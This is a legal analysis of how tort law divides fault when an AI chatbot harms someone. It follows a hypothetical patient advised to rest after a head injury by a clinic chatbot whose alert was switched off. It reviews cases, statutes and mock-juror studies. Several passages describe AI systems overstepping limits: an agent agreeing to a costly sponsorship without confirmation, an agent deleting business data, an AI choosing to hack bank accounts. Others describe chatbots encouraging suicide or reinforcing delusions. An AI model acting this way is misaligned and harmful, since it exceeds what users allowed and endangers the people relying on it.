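The developer and the clinics may have agreed in advance who pays. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's liability. If the clinics had promised to cover the developer against patients' claims, they would owe both shares, or $1,300,000, even if they had little to do with the model's faults. Ana can still sue either company, because she did not sign the contract. The promise is worthless to the developer if the clinics have no money. Courts also often require clear wording before they let a company shift the cost of its own negligence.

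A 2026 Colorado law limits indemnity clauses for claims of discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring, that automated systems influence. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that courts must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, and that a clause cannot indemnify a company for its own violations. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act, Publishes Draft Rules*.

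The law would not apply to Ana, but a similar law for injuries would prevent the clinics from signing away their protection to a developer with more bargaining power. The developer would argue that it owed nothing because running the chatbot without its alert step was not an intended use.

### Where the percentages come from

The factfinder reaches a figure such as 45% by judgement rather than by formula. The Restatement (Third) tells the factfinder to consider how risky each person's conduct was, what they knew or intended, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. The percentages are judgements about each party's responsibility compared with everyone else's, not probabilities of causation. By the time the jury assigns the developer 20%, it has already found that the developer's carelessness was a cause.

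Dividing responsibility is no easier for judges than for jurors. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old Scottish girl stepped out from behind a school minibus and a speeding car hit her. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on her. The appeal judges reduced her share to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50% by three votes to two. Other companies can therefore infer little about what they would owe from the 70–30 split between Meta and Google in *K.G.M.*

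The division of the loss also depends on who appears on the verdict form. In a several-only state, a defendant gains by blaming someone who has settled, disappeared or run out of money, since the victim can't collect that share from anyone else.

Whether a careless defendant can reduce its share of the damages by pointing to an intentional attacker could matter in the cases about attacks by chatbot users. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California court let a bar compare its carelessness with the fault of the man who attacked a customer in its car park. The attacker bore 75% of the fault and the bar 20%, so the bar owed only 20% of the non-economic damages. Florida's Supreme Court refused to allow that comparison in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where a gunman had shot a man in a shop's car park. The Florida legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023,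 but OpenAI is not being sued as a property owner. If *Merrill Crossings* applies to the Florida State University suits, a jury that finds OpenAI careless could not shift most of the damages to the gunman.

### Experiments on blaming the AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. They read about a user and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses. The AI did the hacking in every experiment except the third, where a person did it after an instruction from the AI.

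In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who had asked only for quick money and an AI that had chosen hacking itself. They rated the AI 80 and the user 42. In the second, with about 160 people, those who read that the user had ordered the hacking rated him 82 and the AI 62.

The fourth experiment, also with about 160 people, added a developer:

| What happened | User | AI | Developer |
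|---|---|---|---|
| User asked for money and left the AI unsupervised; developer had not tested it properly | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| User ordered the hacking; developer had ignored worrying test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |

The developer scored about the same whether it had skipped the tests or ignored their results. A lawyer would expect a larger gap, because knowing about a danger usually makes a company more blameworthy. When the user had asked only for money, mentioning the developer also lowered the user's score, from 51 to 38, even though this version added that he had left the AI alone. In the fifth experiment, simply describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that acts on its plans, lowered the user's score to 25. Lawyers could therefore affect the result by how they describe the system.

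Participants rated each party separately and were not asked to divide anything between them, so the developer's 82 and the user's 38 should not be converted into a 68–32 split.

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave them a short lesson on legal fault. Each juror judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as one in which an AI agent deleted business data, and divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

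Of the 190 people in this analysis, 36% had put some fault on the AI in at least one case. Three of them gave the same first answer in a case about a leaked manuscript, but redistributed the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
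| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the company that deployed it, while Juror C moved none of it there and also cut the company's own share by ten percentage points. For a victim with losses like Ana's, an increase in her share from 10% to 25% would cost her $300,000.

Nguyen and colleagues found that at least part of the AI's share of the fault went to the victim or the user in 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. I think this overstates the problem, because it counts people like juror B, who raised everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for that, the figure was 27%, and the victim gained extra fault in only 13 of 95 answers.

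In a final round, the researchers taught some participants rules with cut-offs, like those for modified comparative fault, and showed them what each percentage would mean in dollars. Few moved a share across a cut-off, and those who did gave other reasons. By contrast, an earlier study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on victims in states where that would end the claim, but it could not prove that the rule was the reason.

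Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would help a victim when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to a user with no money, but not when they shift it to the victim, because courts deduct her share from the award before applying the rule.

### What the experiments can tell a court

The participants in both projects read short summaries alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for days and then have to agree with one another. A real verdict form has no line for the AI, so jurors never make the first division that Nguyen and colleagues asked for. They may still blame the AI privately, but nobody has shown that they redistribute that blame as these participants did. A judge could also tell them that the AI's autonomy is no defence, as section 1714.46 provides in California.

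The experiments did not test the split between developer and deployer, which matters most to the clinics. Carro and Lagnado included a developer but no separate deployer. Nguyen and colleagues treated the deployer and developer as one party, reasoning that companies can divide the loss between themselves by contract. So neither project shows whether 45% for the clinics and 20% for the developer is a likely result.

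There is a little more evidence about professionals. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that in American experiments lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. If this finding applies to nurses and to real trials, a nurse who repeated the chatbot's wrong advice might bear a smaller share of the loss than one who gave the same advice after rejecting a chatbot's correct advice.

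I would use these studies to prepare a case, for example to decide whether to ask the judge for an instruction about the AI's legal status. They are not good enough to predict each party's percentage of the loss.

### Dividing fault by type of interaction

Yao proposes a more structured method, which starts from how the person and the AI were working together when things went wrong. If the person used the AI as a simple tool, ordinary product and warning rules apply. Otherwise, there are three possibilities:

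- **Control.** The user sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, much as an independent contractor does. The user is generally not responsible for harmful means they neither controlled nor approved. Responsibility falls on the developer or deployer that let the AI use them.
- **Reliance.** The AI recommends something and a person carries it out. The company's share is larger if the system hid its uncertainty, and the person's share is larger if they ignored clear warnings to check.
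- **Deviation.** The AI drops the task and pursues something nobody asked for. The user is not responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a design defect.

A court would use the interaction log to decide whether the AI was under the user's control or had deviated. It would check whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the AI's permissions, and whether the AI had asked for confirmation before doing something risky.

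In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats this as a question of control, because the sponsorship was still a way of getting him to Davos. Most of the responsibility would fall on the companies if they had set no spending limit and required no confirmation. The user's share would rise if he had knowingly let the agent sign contracts.

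The method is most useful for deciding whether a user should bear any of the loss. It focuses on facts that a log can show, and it protects people from paying for choices they never saw. Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against a company that kept poor logs, which removes one reason to keep poor records.

Yao's framework doesn't produce percentages. Two courts could agree that a case was about reliance, yet one could assign the user 10% of the loss and the other 40%. A lot also depends on whether the system pursued its task badly or departed from it, because a departure replaces a comparison of fault with strict liability. Suppose a chatbot meant to keep a lonely user company starts to discourage him from seeing friends. That could be a means of keeping him company or a new goal, and the log may be consistent with either. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against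 real court decisions, and that it does not help a victim when the responsible party has no money.

The gap is bigger in Ana's case. Her conversation is clearly a case of reliance, so Yao would examine what the chatbot told her about its limits. But the clinics made the most serious mistake before she typed anything, when they decided to switch off the alert. That decision might not appear in the log of her conversation, and the nurse's call would not appear there either.

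*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a causal graph that covers developers, deployers and users as well as the AI systems. Such a graph could include both the alert and the nurse, but the jury would still have to decide how much each one counts.

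## Negligence or product liability: what courts now ask of deployers

Ana has to say what the clinics did wrong before a jury divides the loss from her disability. Plaintiffs usually make several claims at once. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint prepared for the San Francisco courts, pleads negligent entrustment, ordinary negligence, defective design, and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence.

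All five claims can rest on the same events, but the causal question differs. A negligence claim requires that careless conduct caused the injury, while a strict product liability claim requires that a defect caused it, however careful the seller was. Strict liability is a particular worry for deployers because a company that buys a chatbot carefully may still pass a defective one on to its customers.

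### What makes a design defective

California has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff may use either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary user would expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited this test to accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors know that a car should not explode at a stop light, but they need an engineer's help to know how its wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision.

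Ayanian notes that Adam Raine's parents rely on the consumer expectations test. OpenAI could reply that users have no settled expectations of such a new product, or that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. That reply is stronger when a chatbot gets a date wrong in a history essay than when it is alleged to have encouraged a suicidal teenager.

The other test, usually called risk–utility, weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Under the California instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the plaintiff must prove only that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the Restatement (Third) on products liability, which many states follow,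 the plaintiff must instead prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

The alternative design is also used to test but-for causation, by asking whether the plaintiff would still have been injured if the system had been designed that way. She cannot rely on a cheap safeguard to show that the design was defective and then on a much more elaborate one to show that she would have escaped injury.

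For the clinics' chatbot, the obvious alternative is the same system with the alert on. Suppose that 50 patients a year write to it after a head injury, and five of them have a brain bleed. In Ana's replay, the alert reduced uncorrected bad advice from 70% to 5%, which would help 3.25 of the five. If 80% of those helped go to hospital, and prompt care lowers their risk of disability by 45 percentage points, the alert prevents about 1.2 disabilities a year, worth about $2.3 million at $2,000,000 each. If staffing the alert costs $300,000 a year, the design without it is very hard to defend.

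(The right figure here is 45 points and not 60%, because a designer makes the decision before anyone is hurt.)

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. In a strict liability claim in California, the risk must have been known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge of the time. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable company would have warned of the risk. In both kinds of claim, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the same product had carried a proper warning, so the plaintiff has to show that someone would have acted on the warning.

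### How much strict liability helps with causation

If Ana uses the consumer-expectations test, she can call the advice to rest the unsafe performance. The comparison is then a chatbot that told her to go to hospital. She no longer has to prove that the alert would have corrected the advice, which was the 93% link in her chain. If she would have obeyed the chatbot as readily as the clinic's staff, only two links remain:

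| | Ordinary proof | With the heeding presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (the alert was off) | about 45% | about 56% |
| Strict liability (the answer was unsafe) | 48% | 60% |

So strict liability barely improves her position, and without the presumption she loses under either theory. Strict liability helps much more when the complaint is that testing was never done. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff can show that a safer version of the finished model was feasible, without having to prove what the missing tests would have shown.

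Ramakrishnan accepts that strict product liability may be justified for some AI behaviour, but thinks many scholars overestimate how well it fits. A system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, is plausibly part of its design. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are different because developers discover them by automated trial and error. If the real complaint is that nobody tested the weights enough, asking jurors about "an alternative design" may only confuse them.

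Human monitoring fits product liability even less well. If the alert had reached clinic staff and they had ignored it, Ana's chatbot would not have been defective, but the clinics could still have been negligent.

Product liability covers harm from products that someone sells or distributes, so it would not ordinarily help a patient whose hospital used an AI system internally to rank its waiting list. Bystanders may also lose under the consumer-expectations test. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a suit over fertiliser that a bomber had made into a weapon, a federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. A chatbot that helps an attacker may likewise work as its user expects, in which case the victim's claim could fail for the same reason.

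Plaintiffs usually plead both negligence and product liability, but doing so carries a risk. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeal court reasoned that jurors who find a car's design free of defects cannot also find that the manufacturer designed it negligently. Ana should therefore describe the clinics' carelessness as a decision about how to run the service, not only as bad design.

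### Mushrooms, flight charts and apps

The product tests matter only if the chatbot is a product. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, is the main precedent against treating it as one. The Ninth Circuit treated the physical book as a product but not the ideas in it. It worried that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing them.

The court had to explain why its earlier rulings had treated aeronautical charts as products. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), a plane crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings that appeared to have the same scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. The information was correct, but the layout could mislead a pilot. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the layout was fine, but Jeppesen was still liable because the government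 landing procedure it had charted was faulty.

*Winter* compared charts to a compass, because pilots use them as tools, and compared the encyclopedia to a book about using a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot that works out a dose from a patient's weight resembles the chart, while one that explains the history of anaesthesia resembles the encyclopedia. *Brocklesby* poses a problem for deployers because a clinic that puts another company's medical answers into its own service is doing something similar to what Jeppesen did.

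More recent rulings mostly concern apps, and *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that trial courts disagree about whether apps are products. Two California judges reached different conclusions within about a month. In October 2023, Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled that social media platforms were not products, which left the plaintiffs with a negligence claim and a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed the dangers.

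In November, the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers assessed each function of a platform separately instead of ruling on the platform as a whole. She asked whether each function was more like a tangible product or more like ideas and expression. She let a claim about parental controls go forward, for example, because they resemble the locks on medicine bottles and televisions.

Her method suits causation because a plaintiff who identifies a particular function has also identified what to change in the comparison. Ana's alert would probably count as a product-like function, while the advice to rest is closer to expression. K.G.M. still won in 2026 despite Kuhl's ruling, because the jury decided that case on negligence.

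*Rochelle Ameer v. Lyft, Inc* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 2025) is one of the few appellate rulings. Two minors allegedly ordered a ride using a false name, a false email address and an anonymous payment method, planning to steal the driver's car. The driver, Andrew Ameer, was killed. His mother alleged that the app should have verified passengers' identities and ages, and that the same attackers had used the scheme before.

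The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the app was not a product. The appeals court reversed. It thought the app had features of both a product and a service, but Lyft had designed it, released it to the public, and was best placed to control the dangers of its design. One of the three judges dissented in part. Ameer's mother still has to prove causation, by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the app had included identity checks. Lyft may argue that determined carjackers would have got around the checks.

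### *Garcia* and the line between design and ideas

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first ruling of this kind on a chatbot built on a large language model. Judge Conway held that Character.AI is a product where the plaintiff blames a flaw in the app itself, but not where she blames "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The alleged defects included the app's failure to confirm users' ages. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

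Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. Ramakrishnan reads the order as holding that such chatbots are products. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open when the claims went forward. The order's wording supports Ramakrishnan's reading, but the order is one trial judge's ruling on a complaint, and the settlement ended any chance of an appeal.

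The distinction between design and ideas is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a social media app. On Instagram, Meta designs the feed and other people write the posts. A chatbot's sentences come from a model the company trained, so almost any complaint about its words can become a complaint about its design. If courts allow that, the exception for ideas will block few claims. If they refuse, the plaintiff has to identify a feature outside the conversation, such as an age check or an alert, and prove that it would have changed the outcome. Ana can point to such a feature, but a user injured by a single bad answer may not be able to.

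The coordinated California cases may give a fuller answer. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product had been reported by early December. Other courts will face related questions because eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

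### Free speech and Section 230

A company that avoids product liability because its chatbot's output is "ideas" will probably argue next that the First Amendment protects those ideas. This defence also applies to negligence, because awarding damages for words can restrict speech under either type of claim.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the possible consequence unfortunate, since the characters communicate in words just as people do. The objection is serious, particularly because readers have an interest in receiving information whoever produced it. But calling output speech would not end every claim. Courts routinely hold doctors liable for careless advice, even though advice consists of words. A clinic that answers patients' medical questions therefore has a weak claim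 to the protection a novelist has. The speech defence is stronger for a general-purpose chatbot, and Law360 reports that it is already in dispute in Vandana Joshi's suit over the Florida State University shooting.

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast, because the claim was about Snap's own design rather than anybody's post. Plaintiffs have described their complaints as design claims ever since.

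Courts apply this distinction unevenly. Judge Gonzalez Rogers held in 2023 that Section 230 barred design claims about endless scrolling, whereas Judge Kuhl let the K.G.M. jury consider that feature. Kuhl had denied the companies summary judgment under Section 230 in November 2025 (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). In August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel unanimously rejected immunity claims by Meta and TikTok (Ars Technica, *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial*, 2026). Two federal appeals judges have also asked their full court to narrow the immunity (Tech Justice Law Project, *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2026).

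A developer will find it difficult to use both Section 230 and free speech as defences for the same output. Section 230 protects the developer only if somebody else provided the words, and the free-speech defence works best if the words are the developer's own.

Deployers have a slightly better argument under Section 230, because the clinics can say that the developer's model provided the advice to Ana. But the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. If the clinics wrote the system prompt or supplied the medical documents the chatbot used, they probably helped create the answer. Neither defence is very relevant to a claim that the clinics switched off an alert.

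### When a deployer counts as a seller

Not having trained the model does not by itself protect the clinics from product liability. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), a new car went off a freeway and hit a light post, allegedly because of defective brakes. The Supreme Court of California held that the dealer could be strictly liable as well as Ford. Dealers profit from the sale, can press manufacturers to make safer cars, and may be the only defendant an injured buyer can reach.

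*Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) extended strict product liability to an online marketplace. Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery from an overseas company through Amazon, and it exploded and burned her. Amazon argued that it was not the seller. A California appeals court held that it could be liable anyway, because it had stored the battery, taken her payment and shipped the package.

*Bolger* is a good precedent against a company that sells subscriptions to its own branded chatbot built on someone else's model, because the company controls the price, the presentation and the customer's access. A seller that puts its own name on a product may even face the same liability as the manufacturer.

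Other states give sellers more protection. The Supreme Court of Texas refused to treat Amazon as the seller of other companies' goods in *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021). A Texas statute also protects sellers who did not make the product, unless, for example, they took part in its design, altered it in a harmful way or knew about the defect. A deployer that customises its chatbot could easily fall within one of these exceptions.

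Ramakrishnan gives an example in which strict liability for everyone in the chain seems too harsh. A hobbyist downloads a free model, builds it into an application and puts it online. A defect in the model then injures a suicidal user. The hobbyist has little influence over the developer and no good way to spread the cost. A court could make an exception, but each exception makes the law less predictable.

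### The exception for services

The clinics' best defence to strict liability is that they provide medical care, not products. In *Hector v. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center* (1986), a patient blamed a defective pacemaker for her injuries. A California appeal court held that the hospital was not strictly liable, because it was not in the business of selling pacemakers. Although the Missouri Court of Appeals allowed the claim about Lyft's app, it too listed medical services among the things that product liability does not cover.

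The exception can also cover businesses outside medicine. In *Ontiveros v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2008), a gym member was hurt on an exercise machine. A California appeal court rejected strict liability because she had paid mainly for the use of a gym.

On this approach, a free chatbot for existing patients is part of the clinics' service. It could be treated as a product if the clinics sold it separately to the public for $15 a month, with no clinician involved, because many customers would then be paying mainly for the software.

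Under this exception, Ana could sue the developer in strict liability but not the clinics, even though the clinics chose to remove the safeguard. She could still sue the clinics for negligence, which is why negligence remains the main claim against professional deployers.

### Changing the settings

A deployer that configures a model makes some design decisions of its own. It may write the system prompt, choose which documents the model can consult, and decide when a person should take over. If one of those decisions caused the injury, the deployer can't blame the developer's design.

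The developer may be able to blame the deployer. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (New York, 1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a danger the factory had created. The same court reached a similar result in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), where a bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm. The court said that a buyer who understands the safety equipment and how the product will be used may be better placed to decide whether to include it.

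Ana's alert came with the system, and the clinics knew their patients better than the developer did. These cases therefore favour the developer on the design claim. Ana could reply that no medical chatbot should let a customer turn off emergency alerts with one switch.

Ana could also allege that the developer failed to warn the clinics. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about removing a guard, even where the removal defeats a claim about the design. Ana would have to show that the clinics would have left the alert on if the developer had warned them plainly.

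### Choosing and supervising a chatbot

Hospitals have a duty to select and supervise their doctors with care. In *Elam v. College Park Hospital* (1982), a California appeal court held that a hospital could be liable for failing to check the competence of a podiatrist who practised there, although he was not its employee. Applied to AI, the duty might require a clinic to read the developer's test results for a chatbot, try it on realistic emergencies before patients use it, and review a sample of its conversations afterwards.

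If Ana says the clinics chose a bad model, causation is difficult to prove because she has to compare that model with the one a careful clinic would have chosen. Suppose the clinics' model missed 12% of emergencies in tests, and the best competitor missed 10%. If the competitor missed only emergencies that the clinics' model also missed, switching would have caught only 2 of every 12 misses, or about 17%. Her claim would then fail unless she could show that the competitor did much better with messages like hers.

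A claim about supervision could be stronger. If the clinics had received complaints about three similar mistakes in the previous month, a proper review might have led them to fix the problem before she wrote.

### What a business's chatbot tells its customers

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a small sum of money, but it shows how a tribunal can apply negligence to a deployer's chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot is a product. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the answer linked to a page saying that Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel.

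British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada asked why he had not read the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

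The tribunal also accepted that the passenger would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay the full fare. Strictly, then, the but-for test should have compared his position with the one he would have been in if he had not taken the trip. But the tribunal awarded roughly the difference between the full and reduced fares, which put him about where he would have been if the chatbot had been right.

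The case has been more useful to legislators than to injured plaintiffs. California lawmakers discussed it while preparing the law that now prevents defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. The case doesn't make a business liable for every false answer, since Moffatt still had to prove carelessness and reliance. *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) shows the importance of reliance. The radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the answer.

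Ana is closer to Moffatt than to Walters, because she believed what her own clinic's chatbot told her and acted on it. Her claims against the clinics would look roughly like this:

| Route | Wrong alleged | Comparison | Clinics' main defence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence in running the service | Switching off the alert | Same chatbot with the alert on | She would have stayed at home, or prompt care would have failed | Her best claim; the averages favour her only with the heeding presumption or strong evidence about her own habits |
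| Negligent selection | Choosing a model that often missed emergencies | The model a careful clinic would have chosen | Competing models were little better | Weak unless a much safer model was available |
| Negligent supervision | Ignoring earlier mistakes | A clinic that reviewed complaints and fixed the problem | No earlier warning signs, or not enough time to act | Depends on the clinics' records |
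| Negligent misrepresentation | Carelessly letting the chatbot tell her to rest | No misleading advice | They took reasonable care over its accuracy, or her reliance was unreasonable | Plausible, but needs the same medical proof |
| Negligent failure to warn | Not saying that nobody was checking urgent messages | A clear notice with instructions for emergencies | She would have ignored it | Possible as a second claim |
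| Strict liability for design | Supplying a chatbot without a working alert | Same chatbot with the alert on | They provide a medical service and do not sell software | Probably fails |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | Supplying it without an adequate warning | Same chatbot with the warning | The same service exception | Probably fails |

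## Which causation standard should deployers face?

On the averages, there is about a 45% chance that the clinics' carelessness caused Ana's disability, so under ordinary negligence law she recovers nothing. Courts and legislators could choose a different rule. The main candidates are:

| Standard | What the victim must prove | Who loses if the evidence on causation runs out | What protects a careful company |
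|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Carelessness, and that it caused the injury | The victim | Reasonable care |
| Negligence with a malfunction inference | That the system malfunctioned, and that carelessness caused the injury | The victim | Evidence that it took reasonable care |
| Presumption of causation | Carelessness or a defect, and a plausible connection with the injury | The company | Evidence that the injury would have happened anyway |
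| Strict liability | That the system, or a defect in it, caused the injury | The victim | Only having fewer injuries to pay for |

Nearly everyone who writes about this choice has developers in mind, and their arguments may not apply to the clinics. The clinics could not inspect or retrain the model, but they chose to offer it to patients who might have emergencies, and they switched off the alert.

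### Ordinary negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because AI can benefit people who never pay for it. A model that finds security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. If the developer had to pay for every attack but collected only a small part of the benefit to defenders, it might withhold a model that does more good than harm. A jury deciding negligence can weigh both the harm from attacks and the benefit to defenders.

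*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) answers an earlier version of the argument that benefits to outsiders justify limiting liability. Governments can reward useful work directly with grants and tax credits, and Weil thinks letting companies leave their victims uncompensated is a poorly aimed subsidy. The argument is even weaker for the clinics, because their chatbot mostly helps their own patients.

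Ramakrishnan also worries about harms too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more dangerous one, which is also more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and the developer would then keep its assets.

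In his second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose between three safety programmes. Because the developer can lose at most $5 billion, a 1% risk of that disaster costs it only $50 million on average.

| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
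| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for everybody else. Under negligence, it would pick the advanced programme if a jury would accept that as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages. If the jury would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would still pick the basic one, which costs it $60 million instead of $200 million. So on Ramakrishnan's figures, negligence would move a developer that cares only about money to the advanced programme but not to the comprehensive one, although he expects it to encourage both.

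Few deployers could cause a trillion-dollar disaster, but a single injury can bankrupt a small company. A start-up with $300,000 in the bank cannot pay Ana $2,000,000, whichever rule applies. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to ask whether the alert is on.

Third, Ramakrishnan argues that tort liability gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Under negligence, a company can at least point to its testing as proof of care. Strict liability removes that defence, so he expects it to make companies more reluctant to gather evidence of causation.

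This matters less for the clinics. They can review conversations every week and act on what they find within a day, without waiting for anyone to retrain a model. If they had to pay for every disability the missing alert caused, the review would soon save them more than it cost. But that incentive disappears if patients like Ana always lose on causation. Suppose 100 such patients end up disabled, and the missing alert caused about 45 of the disabilities, a loss of $90 million. The clinics would pay nothing, whether or not the law requires proof of carelessness.

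Weil also objects that when nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent a model's behaviour, a court can't identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model may itself be careless, and that he has found no case in which an AI developer raised Weil's point as a defence. The objection has even less force against a deployer, because a court can easily identify the missing precaution. The clinics could have kept the chatbot from answering questions about head injuries.

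### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Some accidents are themselves evidence of carelessness, a principle lawyers call *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and the English court did not make him prove what the warehouse workers had done wrong.

Ramakrishnan would extend it to AI models that behave in clearly unacceptable ways, such as encouraging suicide or confirming the beliefs of an evidently psychotic user. To identify such behavior, a court might ask whether it would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or whether it breaches a clear expectation of safety. The plaintiff could then reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find the developer careless unless the developer proved otherwise.

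His reason is practical. Many of the experts who could explain a developer's mistake to a jury used to work for the leading AI companies, or depend on them for access to their models. A plaintiff may therefore have all the documents but no expert willing to interpret them.

Applying the inference to a deployer can put the blame on the wrong company. If a chatbot encourages suicide, that suggests the developer tested it badly, but a clinic that licensed it may have followed every instruction. Plaintiffs might cite *Ybarra v. Spangard* (Supreme Court of California, 1944), in which a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The court let him use the inference against all the doctors and nurses who had charge of him while he was unconscious. But those doctors and nurses were all looking after the same patient, whereas a deployer is not present when a developer trains a model.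 The inference is fairer to deployers if it covers only failures in things they control, such as the alert.

A malfunction rule can also discourage safety measures if it is applied too broadly. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that developers program AI safety measures with goals such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful message that gets through departs from what the developer intended. The Restatement (Third) on products liability treats such departures as malfunctions, which makes the developer strictly liable however careful it was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". Under such a rule, a clinic whose alert missed one message in a thousand would be automatically liable for that message, while a clinic that never had an alert could still argue that its design was reasonable.

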